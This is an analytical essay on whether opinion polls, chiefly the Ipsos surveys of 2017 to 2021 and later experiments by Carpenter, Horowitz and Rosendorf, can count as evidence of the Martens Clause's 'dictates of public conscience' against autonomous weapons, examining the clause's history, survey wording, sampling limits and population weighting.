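# Opinion polls as evidence of the "dictates of public conscience" against autonomous weapons

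## How did opinion polls become a legal argument against autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners for a ban on such weapons argue from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. They say this law protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers a weapon. Since opinion polls show that most people oppose autonomous weapons, they argue, the public conscience is against them and states should prohibit them. The polls come mainly from the market research company Ipsos, whose surveys between 2017 and 2021 each covered more than twenty countries.

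Opinion polls are an unusual basis for a legal argument, because international law comes mainly from treaties and from custom, meaning practices that states generally follow and accept as legally required. Polls enter the argument through the Martens Clause, a sentence about the public conscience that a Russian diplomat drafted in 1899.

### The Martens Clause

The diplomat was Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, and the sentence is now called the Martens Clause. Its modern version is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that extends the protections of the Geneva Conventions. In cases that no international agreement covers, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles of international law derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", a phrase that no treaty defines.

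Martens wrote the clause to rescue a negotiation about military occupation. Ivanenko (2022) recounts the dispute in *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*. Delegates to the Hague Peace Conference had already agreed on the articles of a convention on land war when Édouard Descamps of Belgium, speaking for Europe's smaller states, demanded a right for people under occupation to take up arms. The major powers objected that this would legalise treachery and brutality against their troops, and the smaller states threatened to walk out. Martens, who chaired the commission in charge of the text, had one night to find a solution. In the morning he proposed leaving the articles unchanged and adding a general assurance to the preamble that, until states issued a more complete code, people would remain protected by principles that result from the usages of "civilized nations",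 "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". The delegates accepted the proposal unanimously.

Scholars disagree about how much the drafters meant by the Martens Clause. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese thought it had no humanitarian purpose and was merely "an expedient way out of a diplomatic deadlock". Minai (2023), in *The Belgian Martens Clause*, examined the minutes of the twelve meetings at which a subcommission drafted the convention, sorted 1,721 passages by theme, and concluded that Cassese's view needs challenging. Minai also found that the dispute was not simply between great powers and small ones, as is usually told, since Britain supported Belgium while France and the United States stayed out of it. On either account, the delegates' dispute was about people resisting an occupier, not about weapons, and modern opinion polling did not begin until decades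 later.

The drafters of the 1977 Protocol moved the clause from the preamble to the first article and dropped the reference to civilised nations. In its commentary on the Protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the clause a "dynamic factor" that keeps the principles applicable to new situations and technology. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2018) points out that most treaties prohibiting weapons since 1925 have repeated the clause in some form. One of them is the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons.

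### The Campaign and the talks

That treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations agreement. Its member states held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and began formal talks in 2017. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In November 2026, midway through the treaty's review conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling the instrument's legal status. There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, and the argument from public conscience depends on that gap.

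The main non-governmental advocate of a treaty is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began its public work in 2013 and had 75 members by August 2018. Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition, coordinated it while the argument took shape, and wrote the fullest legal case. The coalition later commissioned surveys from Ipsos.

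### From a "large number" to a majority

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch (2014) later described as "the first major civil society report on the topic". The report brought the Martens Clause into the debate without claiming that a majority opposed autonomous weapons. It said that experts and laypeople held a range of strong opinions about machines that could kill without human supervision, and that while there was "no consensus", a "large number" of people found the idea "shocking and unacceptable". It argued that states should take that view into account when they work out what public conscience dictates. Within months the political scientist Charli Carpenter discussed the passage alongside survey data from the United States on the blog Duck of Minerva.

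In August 2018 Human Rights Watch, again with the Harvard clinic, published the fullest version of the argument, *Heed the Call*. Its lead writer was Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who works at both organisations. *Heed the Call* defines the dictates of public conscience as shared moral guidelines that shape what states and individuals do. "Conscience" implies a sense of right and wrong or, in a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Peter Asaro, "feeling compelled by, or believing in, a specific moral obligation or duty". "Public" means that the guidelines reflect the concerns of many kinds of people and institutions. The report uses the opinions of the public and of governments to identify these guidelines, an approach that builds on an article by the jurist Theodor Meron.

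Human Rights Watch uses polls as evidence of the public's opinion, but says that by themselves they "are not sufficient measures of the public conscience", partly because the wording of a question can influence the answers and partly because people may answer without any moral reflection. It gives more weight to experts, who have often deliberated on the matter at length, and thinks their open letters and statements "reflect conscience even better than surveys do". The space it gives to each kind of evidence fits this ranking. Four surveys, including the 2017 Ipsos survey, take up two paragraphs, followed by pages on a joint letter from more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, a declaration by more than 160 religious leaders, a call for a ban signed by more than 3,500 scientists, and a pledge by AI researchers to take no part in building the weapons.

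The remaining evidence comes from governments. By mid-2018, 26 states had called for a ban, and almost every state that spoke at the CCW meeting of April 2018 had stressed the need for human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch treats a requirement of human control as equivalent to a ban on weapons that lack it, which lets it cite as evidence many states that had never asked for a ban. Unlike surveys of private citizens, government opinion can also directly help to show *opinio juris*, a state's belief that a practice is legally required, which is one of the two elements of customary law.

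The authors do not always follow their own caution about polls. They write that, according to the surveys, most people found it unacceptable to delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. But in one of those surveys, by the Open Roboethics Initiative in 2015, although 56 percent of respondents opposed the weapons, only 34 percent of all respondents said this was because humans should always make such decisions. The authors also ask governments to voice their objections "in order further to develop the existing public conscience", so campaigners hope to strengthen public conscience as well as report it.

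### The shorter version

Docherty (2018) cited no polls in *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, the text of remarks to CCW delegates that August. Docherty pointed first to the statements of states and then to researchers, companies, faith leaders and Nobel laureates, and mentioned the general public in half a sentence, without a figure.

Four months later, in December 2018, the Campaign commissioned its own poll from Ipsos. Of the people surveyed in 26 countries, 61 percent said they opposed the use of autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2019) announced the following month. Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* opens by saying that public opinion is "in line with" the call for action, and its next sentence declares that it is time to negotiate a treaty, with no legal reasoning in between. On this reading, the poll is ordinary political pressure, and the Campaign openly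 wanted it for that purpose. Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019), a handbook for activists, says the organisers must show that the public is "onside" in order "to demonstrate the political saliency of this cause".

The same handbook also contains the legal version, in an essay on the legal arguments against autonomous weapons by Docherty and Matthew Griechen of the Harvard clinic. The Campaign's "Legal Arguments" brochure lists the December 2018 survey under the heading of public conscience, so a number gathered to impress governments is also used as evidence about a legal standard. Docherty worked on both the brochure and the longer *Heed the Call*, and the brochure's case differs mostly in relying more heavily on polls. *Heed the Call* presents polls alongside a warning about them and a long record of what experts and governments have said, while the brochure has little room for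 either.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.
2. Where no specific treaty applies, the Martens Clause makes the dictates of public conscience a standard for judging a weapon.
3. Public opinion is evidence of what the public conscience dictates.
4. Surveys show that most people oppose autonomous weapons.
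5. Autonomous weapons therefore fail the standard, and states should ban them.

The careful version of the argument, which Docherty and her co-authors made in 2018, requires only that polls be some evidence of public conscience, to be weighed with much else. The short version goes directly from a survey to a verdict on the weapons, so it has to assume that a poll is enough. Human Rights Watch explicitly rejects that assumption.

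No treaty mentions autonomous weapons by name. A critic might still argue that the law already covers them, since even Human Rights Watch accepts that general rules apply to them. Those rules require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage.

The legal force of the Martens Clause is far more contentious. Some lawyers regard public conscience as an independent source of law, while others see it only as a reminder of customary law or a guide to interpretation. A philosopher writing about the question on the ICRC's blog in 2017 said he could not hope to settle it. The United States told the April 2015 CCW meeting that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", but accepted that humanity and public conscience offered a relevant framework for discussing the ethics.

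Social scientists and philosophers also dispute the step from public opinion to public conscience. A person can oppose a weapon because it seems unreliable, because the survey question made it sound frightening, or because killing by machine seems wrong, and only the last is plainly a matter of conscience. It is easier to establish that a majority holds a view, but what that view is depends on what the pollsters asked.

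Campaigners tend to conclude both that autonomous weapons would already breach the Martens Clause and that states ought to write a new treaty against them, without separating the two claims. Human Rights Watch asserts both, and explains that a treaty would "eliminate any uncertainty" about the law. But someone who thinks the clause prohibits nothing by itself can reject the first claim and still accept widespread public opposition to the weapons as a good reason to negotiate one.

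## What did the Ipsos surveys ask, and what did they find?

For *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of ...* (2019), Ipsos explained the weapons to respondents before asking their opinion. It said that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which "would be capable of independently selecting targets" and attacking them without human intervention. It added that these weapons differed from current drones because humans select and attack the targets when using a drone. Ipsos then asked how respondents felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". They could strongly or somewhat support it, strongly or somewhat oppose it, or say they were not sure.

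Ipsos asked about the use of the weapons, not whether states should ban them or whether they are lawful. Someone might oppose their use but reject a treaty because they expect other states to break it, or might want their own country to develop the weapons as a deterrent. Human Rights Watch nevertheless opened its January 2019 announcement by saying that people "oppose the development" of such weapons. When it wrote about the next survey, it referred to "using" them, which matches the question.

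The wording also changed once. According to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), respondents in all three surveys read the same text. But Mines Action Canada's *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems*, published the same week as the first results, quotes a 2017 version that omits the word "lethal" and says the systems "are capable" of selecting targets rather than "would be". Human Rights Watch acknowledged at the time that the 2018 question "slightly revises" the earlier one. The change is small, but the word "lethal" might well put people off, so the 2017 figure is not strictly comparable with the later two.

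### The three surveys

| Fieldwork | Countries | People | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 to 25 | 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The Campaign commissioned the second and third surveys, but the first seems to have been Ipsos's own. Ipsos asked the question in its monthly international survey, named no client, and published the results under the headline *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, which a campaigner for a ban would be unlikely to choose. Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the Campaign, welcomed the results, attributed them to Ipsos, and did not claim that campaigners had paid for them. If Ipsos did act alone, its survey found majority opposition to the weapons before the Campaign had any part in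 the polling.

The published figures for that first survey are inconsistent. Ipsos said it covered 25 countries but listed 24. It gave a total of 11,500 people, but also reported samples of at least 1,000 in each of twelve countries, which would add up to at least 12,000. Human Rights Watch counted 23 countries, all of which Ipsos surveyed again in 2018.

Opposition in those 23 countries averaged 61 percent in 2018, so the rise from 56 percent did not come from adding new countries. Most of it came from six countries. Opposition rose by 24 points in China, 21 in Turkey, 13 each in France, Poland and Hungary, and 12 in South Korea, which together would lift a 23-country average by about four points. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign, said "public sentiment is hardening", but the average hardly changed in the next survey.

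For that last survey, Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* both report 62 percent opposed, while Ipsos reports 61. The national results that Human Rights Watch published average 61.4 percent, which supports Ipsos's figure. Human Rights Watch also put the number of respondents at "nearly 19,000", about 1,500 fewer than Ipsos did. Neither difference changes the overall finding, although the rise since 2017 that the Campaign reported is six points using 62 percent and five using 61.

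In the last survey, 60 percent of men and 63 percent of women opposed the weapons. More men than women supported them, 26 percent compared with 17 percent, and more women were unsure. Opposition varied more by age, from 54 percent among people under 35 to 69 percent among those aged 50 to 74. Ipsos surveyed no one over 64 in 2018, so the older respondents it added may have slightly raised the later figure for opposition.

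### Who answered

Ipsos drew its respondents from online panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. These are non-probability samples. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, which lets statisticians calculate a margin of error. Ipsos says such margins do not apply to its polls and instead publishes "credibility intervals", which estimate precision using a statistical model. These intervals cannot account for people who could not take part because they are not online.

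In 16 of the 26 countries surveyed in 2018, mostly rich ones, Ipsos considered internet access wide enough for the sample to represent the population within the ages covered. In the other ten (Brazil, China, Colombia, India, Israel, Mexico, Peru, Russia, South Africa and Turkey), it described its respondents as a "more affluent, connected population". Those ten countries held more than three quarters of the combined population of the 26. Weighting the answers to match the census corrects for having too many young men in the sample, for example, but not for leaving out people without internet access.

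The three Ipsos surveys also covered only one African country, South Africa, and none in South-East Asia.

### National swings beneath a steady average

Average opposition stayed at 61 percent between the second and third surveys, but opposition in several countries changed substantially. The table gives the percentage opposed. Most figures in the first column were calculated by subtracting the 2017-to-2018 changes reported by Human Rights Watch from the 2018 figures.

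| Country | 2017 | 2018 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 52 | 46 | 62 |
| China | 36 | 60 | 53 |
| France | 46 | 59 | 47 |
| Israel | not surveyed | 41 | 53 |
| Poland | 49 | 62 | 65 |
| Russia | 69 | 59 | 58 |
| South Korea | 62 | 74 | 65 |
| Turkey | 57 | 78 | 73 |

Results from samples of this size usually change somewhat between surveys by chance. For 2018, Ipsos gave intervals of ±5.0 points for a sample of 1,000 and ±6.5 for one of 500, adjusted for the precision lost through weighting. A change between two surveys contains the error of both. If the later survey was as precise as the earlier one, the margin of error for a change is √(5.0² + 5.0²), or about 7 points, for the larger samples and √(6.5² + 6.5²), or about 9 points, for the smaller ones.

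By this test, four of the 26 national changes after 2018 are too large to be explained by sampling error: Brazil rose 16 points, Israel rose 12, Japan rose 11 (from 48 to 59 percent) and France fell 12. If Ipsos used the usual 95 percent intervals, chance alone would produce one or two such changes. The falls of 9 points in South Korea and the Netherlands, and of 7 in China, are slightly too small to pass the test.

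Ipsos did not explain these swings. The oddest was in France, where opposition rose by 13 points and then fell back almost exactly to where it had started. French opinion may have changed twice in four years, but it is at least as likely that the 2018 panel was unusual in some way, in which case the true error is larger than the published interval. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed the largest increases in opposition since 2018, led by Brazil and Israel, but did not list the decreases, although opposition had fallen in 11 countries and risen in 13.

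The swings do little to weaken the general finding that opponents outnumber supporters, which held in 27 of 28 countries in the last Ipsos survey. The exception was India, where 56 percent supported the weapons. But the swings make it risky to rely heavily on one country's result. Human Rights Watch drew attention to majorities against the weapons in five countries that were developing them: Russia (58 percent), the United Kingdom (56), the United States (55), China (53) and Israel (53). With intervals of 5 to 6.5 points, the last three figures cannot be distinguished from 50 percent. The figures for China, Israel and Russia also describe the better-connected part of the population.

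### Counting people instead of countries

The headline figure of 61 percent is close to a plain average of national results, in which Hungary counts as much as India. Such an average reasonably summarises how widespread an opinion is among countries, but it does not give the share of the world's people who hold it. Ipsos has since cautioned, in *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), that its country average does not account for population and is "not intended to suggest a total result".

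The calculation below shows how much this matters by averaging the 26 countries' 2018 percentages, weighted by population. The population figures are United Nations estimates for 2018, rounded to the nearest million.

| | Population (millions) | Share of total | Opposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,353 | 30% | 37% | 50% |
| China | 1,428 | 32% | 60% | 32% |
| Other 24 countries | 1,732 | 38% | 58.5% | 22% |
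| All 26 countries | 4,513 | 100% | 52.5% | 33.6% |

The opposition figure in the last row is 0.30 × 37 + 0.32 × 60 + 0.38 × 58.5 = 52.5. Opponents still outnumber supporters, but their lead shrinks from 39 points to 19. India accounts for most of the difference, and without it about 59 percent would be opposed and 27 percent in support. The same method gives about 51 percent opposed in the last survey.

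Weighting the results by population lowers the majority from 61 percent to 52.5, which shows that its size depends heavily on whether one counts countries or people. Neither figure measures world opinion, so the surveys don't show that three in five people in the world oppose autonomous weapons. India makes up 30 percent of the weighted total, but its result rests on the answers of 576 people from the connected and better-off part of the population, and nobody knows whether rural Indians would say the same. Even if those 576 were typical, an error of 6.5 points in the Indian result would move the total by two points. The weighting also uses whole populations, including children, though Ipsos surveyed only people of working age.

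### Why opponents objected

Ipsos asked people who opposed the weapons which of several concerns they shared. In 2018, 66 percent agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 45 percent worried about technical failure, 21 percent said the weapons would be illegal, and 10 percent thought them too expensive. Ipsos printed two totals for the concern that the weapons would be "unaccountable", 54 percent in one half of its table and 48 percent in the other. The national figures average between 53 and 55 percent, depending on whether respondents or countries are weighted equally, so 54 is probably right and 48 a misprint.

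When Ipsos asked opponents what concerned them, they could choose several answers, and on average they chose about two. Human Rights Watch wrote that Ipsos had asked what concerned them "the most", but the figures show only how many people shared each concern, not which one mattered most to them.

These are also percentages of opponents, who made up 61 percent of the sample. Of everyone surveyed, about 40 percent (0.66 × 0.61) gave the moral reason and about 13 percent (0.21 × 0.61) gave illegality. The moral objection was by far the most common, but only a minority of all respondents were recorded as holding it. In France 85 percent of opponents chose it, or half of all French respondents, while in Israel half of opponents did, or about a fifth of all Israeli respondents. The last survey found nearly the same pattern, with 66 percent of opponents choosing the moral reason and 24 percent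 illegality.

The 40 percent is best read as a minimum, because Ipsos did not give the list to people who were unsure or in favour, and some of them may have had moral misgivings that other considerations outweighed. The 13 percent does not measure how many people believe the weapons are illegal, since someone can believe this without naming it as a worry.

### Later polls

Another polling company, YouGov, did ask about a ban in October 2019. It asked people in ten European countries whether their country "should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 73 percent said yes, 13 percent said no, and the rest were unsure or preferred not to answer. Support ranged from 60 percent in Finland, where 28 percent did not know, to 81 percent in Ireland. Human Rights Watch says the Campaign commissioned the poll, while the Dutch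 peace organisation PAX says it commissioned the poll itself.

Six of the ten countries had also been in the 2018 Ipsos survey, and in five of them a larger share wanted a ban than had opposed the weapons' use. The figures were 75 and 58 percent in Italy, and 80 and 68 percent in the Netherlands. Only Germany showed the reverse, at 69 and 72 percent. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots* acknowledges that the two companies measured different things, yet finds "a clear and growing desire" for action in the comparison. Answers to two different questions cannot show growth. People may find it easier to agree that their country should "work towards" a ban than to take a position on a weapon.

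The YouGov poll is still the better evidence that people want a treaty, because it asked them whether they did. But it covered a narrower range of countries. All ten governments already agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force, and none of the ten countries was among the military powers that had most strongly resisted a treaty.

Ipsos ran another survey in September and October 2024, for the organisation Lex International. It asked 20,025 people in 27 countries about the development of autonomous weapons as well as their use. The Ipsos announcement describes the method and links to the questionnaire but contains no results, so the poll does not yet provide evidence for either side.

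The most recent figures come from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in early 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to killing without human involvement. In every country they rated that last use lowest, but not very low. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the middle, the average was 3.89 in the United Kingdom, 4.15 in Germany, 4.42 in France and 4.65 in Italy. Many people gave no rating, including about a quarter of the British sample and a third of the French.

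The same respondents also said how far they agreed that using lethal autonomous weapons is "morally unacceptable". The averages were 5.52 in the United Kingdom and 5.65 in Germany, well towards the strong-agreement end of the scale. Part of the gap probably comes from the example respondents rated, a "defence system" that destroys enemy units on the battlefield, which sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent to attack. Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who held the moral objection more strongly gave this system lower ratings, but that general belief in the benefits of AI predicted the rating about four times as strongly.

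## Do survey answers show what the public conscience demands?

Conscience, in the sense Human Rights Watch borrowed from Peter Asaro, involves a felt moral duty, while an opinion may rest on convenience. A lower price might change the minds of people who oppose autonomous weapons because of their cost, but not of people who believe it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill.

Some opponents fall between the two. They may object that the weapons will kill civilians by mistake, which is a moral reason, but one that would no longer apply if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Much of the argument over the polls is about whether such an objection counts as a dictate of conscience.

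### Sparrow's objections to polling

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has himself argued against autonomous weapons, gave four objections to polling in a 2017 post on the ICRC's blog. First, the relevant public is the whole world, and nobody has a reliable way to find out what most of the world thinks about anything. Second, answers change with the wording of the question. Third, too few people know enough about the weapons, which were then mostly hypothetical, for their answers to carry much moral weight. Fourth, opinion can change so fast that, if the law followed it, nobody could say what the law was at any moment.

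The Ipsos surveys support the first of these worries, since they left out most of Africa and everyone without internet access. They give less support to the worry about rapid change. National results swung, but the average hardly moved between 2018 and 2021. A lawyer could in any case require a majority to last for some years before giving it any weight.

The objection about ignorance is only partly convincing. Jungherr and colleagues note that autonomous drones now play an important part in Ukraine's defence, so the weapons are less hypothetical than they were, though many people still know little about them. But people can judge that no machine should decide to kill while knowing little more than what the weapon does, even if they would need to know a good deal about sensors and software to judge whether it will mistake a farmer for a fighter.

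Sparrow also doubts that experts are a better guide, although Human Rights Watch ranks them above polls. People with expertise in the ethics of new weapons tend to be citizens of the powerful countries developing them, and are often close to the military. This objection does not fit the religious leaders and Nobel laureates whom Human Rights Watch cites well. Their statements have a different weakness, because people choose whether to sign open letters and nobody counts those who decline.

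### Conscience as the outcome of a debate

Sparrow instead looks for the public conscience in the results of public debate. He distinguishes "the conscience of the public", a mere sum of individual opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusions of an open and inclusive process of deliberation. The idea comes from theorists of deliberative democracy, who argue that people must give reasons to convince others, and that this draws them away from narrow self-interest towards the common good. The more varied the participants, the more confident everyone can be that reason supports the outcome. Experts take part, but the wider public tests their claims.

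Parliamentary technology assessment could provide a setting for such a debate. Some parliaments have offices that study new technologies for legislators, such as the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag. The Danish Board of Technology went further, and from 1987 it held consensus conferences, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and then wrote a report. Such panels would answer the objection about ignorance, because their members learn about a subject before they judge it and have to explain their verdict. But each panel would represent only one country, and the governments that most want autonomous weapons would have little reason to convene one.

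Campaigners cannot yet meet Sparrow's standard. Nobody has organised a worldwide deliberation on autonomous weapons, and he does not explain who would decide when it was over or what it had concluded. He also does not claim that the public conscience, as he understands it, rules the weapons out. On his account, the Ipsos results are at most material for the debate.

### Asking people for their reasons

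A survey can get closer to conscience if the pollster lets people explain their answers. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried this with 1,000 Americans in 2013 and published the first results on Duck of Minerva. She contrasted human-piloted drones with weapons that make targeting and firing decisions on their own, and asked how people felt about the trend towards using the autonomous ones in war. Fifty-five percent were opposed (nearly 40 percent strongly), 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were not sure. In a second question, 53 percent supported the campaign for a ban.

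Carpenter also tested whether the wording mattered by having some respondents read about "robotic weapons" and others about "lethal robots". The difference had no effect, according to Millar and Moon (2016) in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. This is some reason to think that Ipsos had little effect on the answers when it added the word "lethal" to its question in 2018.

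Carpenter then sorted people's written reasons by theme and described the results in a 2014 article, now on the political science site Good Authority. Three of the four most common themes among opponents were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". One opponent wrote that killing "should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack". Others expressed simple revulsion, which Asaro calls the "ugh factor". Some had practical worries, such as terrorists hacking the weapons, but very few mentioned a robot uprising. Supporters wrote mostly about protecting American troops and national security. Few mentioned foreign civilians, and hardly anyone suggested that machines might commit fewer war crimes than people.

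Carpenter later concluded that although opinion might be split, the public conscience "clearly favors caution". This claim is more persuasive when based on her survey than on Ipsos's list of concerns, because her respondents had to find the moral language themselves. Still, people often react first and look for a respectable reason afterwards. Carpenter also had to decide which reasons were moral. She counted the protection of American troops as self-interest, although citizens may well feel a duty towards soldiers who fight for them. Concern for civilians, one of the opponents' main themes, is also a moral reason that better technology could remove.

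### Horowitz's experiment

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran an experiment to test how firm this opposition was and published it in *Research & Politics* in early 2016. A baseline group of Americans read a description much like Carpenter's and said whether they approved of the United States developing autonomous weapons. Of this group, 48 percent were opposed, 38 percent were in favour and 15 percent were unsure.

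Horowitz gave other groups more information. He told some that the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases, and others that they would be used to attack. He also told some that the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives, and others that they would not. Support rose significantly when he presented the weapons as more useful or necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, so it was "too early" to argue that public opposition shows autonomous weapons violate the public conscience provision of the Martens Clause.

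Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva in March 2016 that leading questions can get people to say almost anything, so the best evidence of what they think is what they say unprompted. She added that Horowitz had prompted people in only one direction, when he could have described weapons that malfunctioned, slaughtered civilians or made war more likely, all of which people in her own survey had worried about. Her main objection was that he had measured how far people will depart from their moral views for practical reasons when an expert invites them to, rather than conscience. In a later comment she wrote that he had asked people "to turn their consciences off" in order to answer.

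Horowitz answered a week later that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested whether opposition persists once people hear the arguments they would hear in a real debate, and found that it weakened. Horowitz argued that most people know little about foreign policy, so their answers may be what the political scientist John Zaller calls "non-attitudes", made up on the spot without a settled view. Politicians and campaigners will frame the issue long before a government decides anything. He added that no question is neutral, including Carpenter's. A pacifist, for example, would tell her that he opposed autonomous weapons simply because they are weapons. Horowitz thought that asking for written reasons doesn't solve the problem, because many people find their moral attitudes hard to put into words.

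In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of the reply, Horowitz (2016) disputed the idea that only moral beliefs count. He pointed out that the Martens Clause does not say this. Even if it did, he argued, people can reach a moral conclusion by weighing costs and benefits, unless the clause somehow rules out judging an act by its likely consequences.

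### Which points survive

Carpenter was right that the experiment was lopsided, but she overstated how much. Horowitz told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others, which does little to favour them. But he admitted that no group was told they were worse, and he suspected that telling people so would have increased opposition. His results therefore cannot show what people would think after hearing both sides. They do show that opinion can change, because one-sided information is enough to test that. Carpenter herself accepted that public opinion is malleable.

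Her reply is stronger against the further claim that malleable opinion casts doubt on conscience, because people can hold a moral view and still give way under pressure. She cited research by Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and colleagues, who found that a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout the Bush years, even though some wavered when they imagined a ticking bomb. A shift among some respondents does not prove that the rest had no moral conviction.

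Carpenter is less successful when she tries to make the same point with Horowitz's numbers. She wrote that 50 percent of his respondents remained strongly opposed even after he told them the weapons were necessary and effective. But only 48 percent of the baseline group were opposed, so by her figure the favourable description would have slightly raised opposition, contrary to his finding. She did not say which group the 50 percent came from, but it may have been one that was told the weapons were no more effective than others.

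Millar and Moon, who both worked with the Open Roboethics initiative, identified another problem with the experiment. They imagined asking people whether their government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People could answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron was, because they would really be answering a question about terrorism. Similarly, when Horowitz mentioned the protection of American personnel, he may have learned more about loyalty to the troops than about autonomy. They objected less to his statement that the weapons were more effective, since that at least describes the weapons. They thought Carpenter's question was well designed.

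Horowitz's remark that no question is neutral also applies to the Ipsos poll. Like Carpenter's question, the Ipsos question contrasts autonomous weapons with drones, which draws attention to the absence of a human. It also mentions moral implications, which invites a moral answer, though that may not be a flaw in a poll about conscience. But Ipsos recorded respondents' first reactions to a short description, and the exchange gives no reason to think those reactions would persist through a public argument about protecting soldiers.

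### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested whether people would change their minds because of the risk to civilians, a reason that is harder to dismiss as self-interest. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations-backed operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Respondents chose between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one for a strike on a suspected training camp in a village. The researchers varied the stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

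With no information about that risk, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. When people learned that the two drones were equally likely to make such mistakes, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. They rose about tenfold again when the piloted drone was modestly more error-prone. The odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not, so these results can be turned back into approximate percentages:

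- No information: 7 / 93 = 0.075, or 7 percent.
- Equal risk: 0.075 × 2.01 = 0.15, or about 13 percent.
- Piloted drone modestly riskier: 0.15 × 10.24 = 1.55, or about 60 percent.

Making the piloted drone much riskier produced no further significant increase. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference either.

Dignity mattered less. A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the same people how strongly they agreed with statements such as "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to choose the piloted drone, but many chose the autonomous one when the piloted drone was more likely to hit civilians. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and by an autonomous one. Yet 41 percent thought that killing by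 a computer program was less ethical, so people can object morally to the weapons without thinking of dignity.

Rosendorf and colleagues concluded that the public will support autonomous weapons if the weapons prove better at telling civilians from fighters. Choosing the drone that kills fewer civilians is a moral choice, arguably a more conscientious one than insisting on a human pilot even if more civilians die, so these results do not show that the original opposition was amoral. If most people reason this way, their conscience demands fewer civilian deaths, and they oppose autonomous weapons only as long as they believe the machines are worse at sparing civilians. They currently do believe this. In another sample of 300 people, the average estimated risk of hitting the wrong target was around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one.

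By the same calculation, however, about a third of respondents still preferred the piloted drone even when the researchers described it as much more likely than the autonomous one to hit civilians. Some may not have believed the figures, but others probably objected to the autonomous drone because of its autonomy, like the respondent who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

The experiment offered a choice between two drones, so people who opposed the strike itself could not say so. All the participants were American, and the enemy was a terrorist group, which people may be more willing to see killed by any means. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended the research to Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded to the risk of error in similar ways, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group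 or an aggressive state, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Support was highest in China.

Fear of technical failure, one of the reasons people gave to Ipsos, looks like a practical worry, but it may be a moral objection if the failure would kill civilians. About 40 percent of all respondents said the weapons would cross a moral line. Some of them may be willing to accept a machine that made fewer mistakes, but Ipsos did not ask.

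### Measuring the moral objection separately

In most surveys, people are asked whether they oppose autonomous weapons and, at best, why. Jungherr and colleagues measured moral objection separately in a 2026 survey of nine countries. They asked whether lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, whether they violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. They combined the three answers into a score for what they call principled opposition, and compared it with people's ratings of six military uses of AI.

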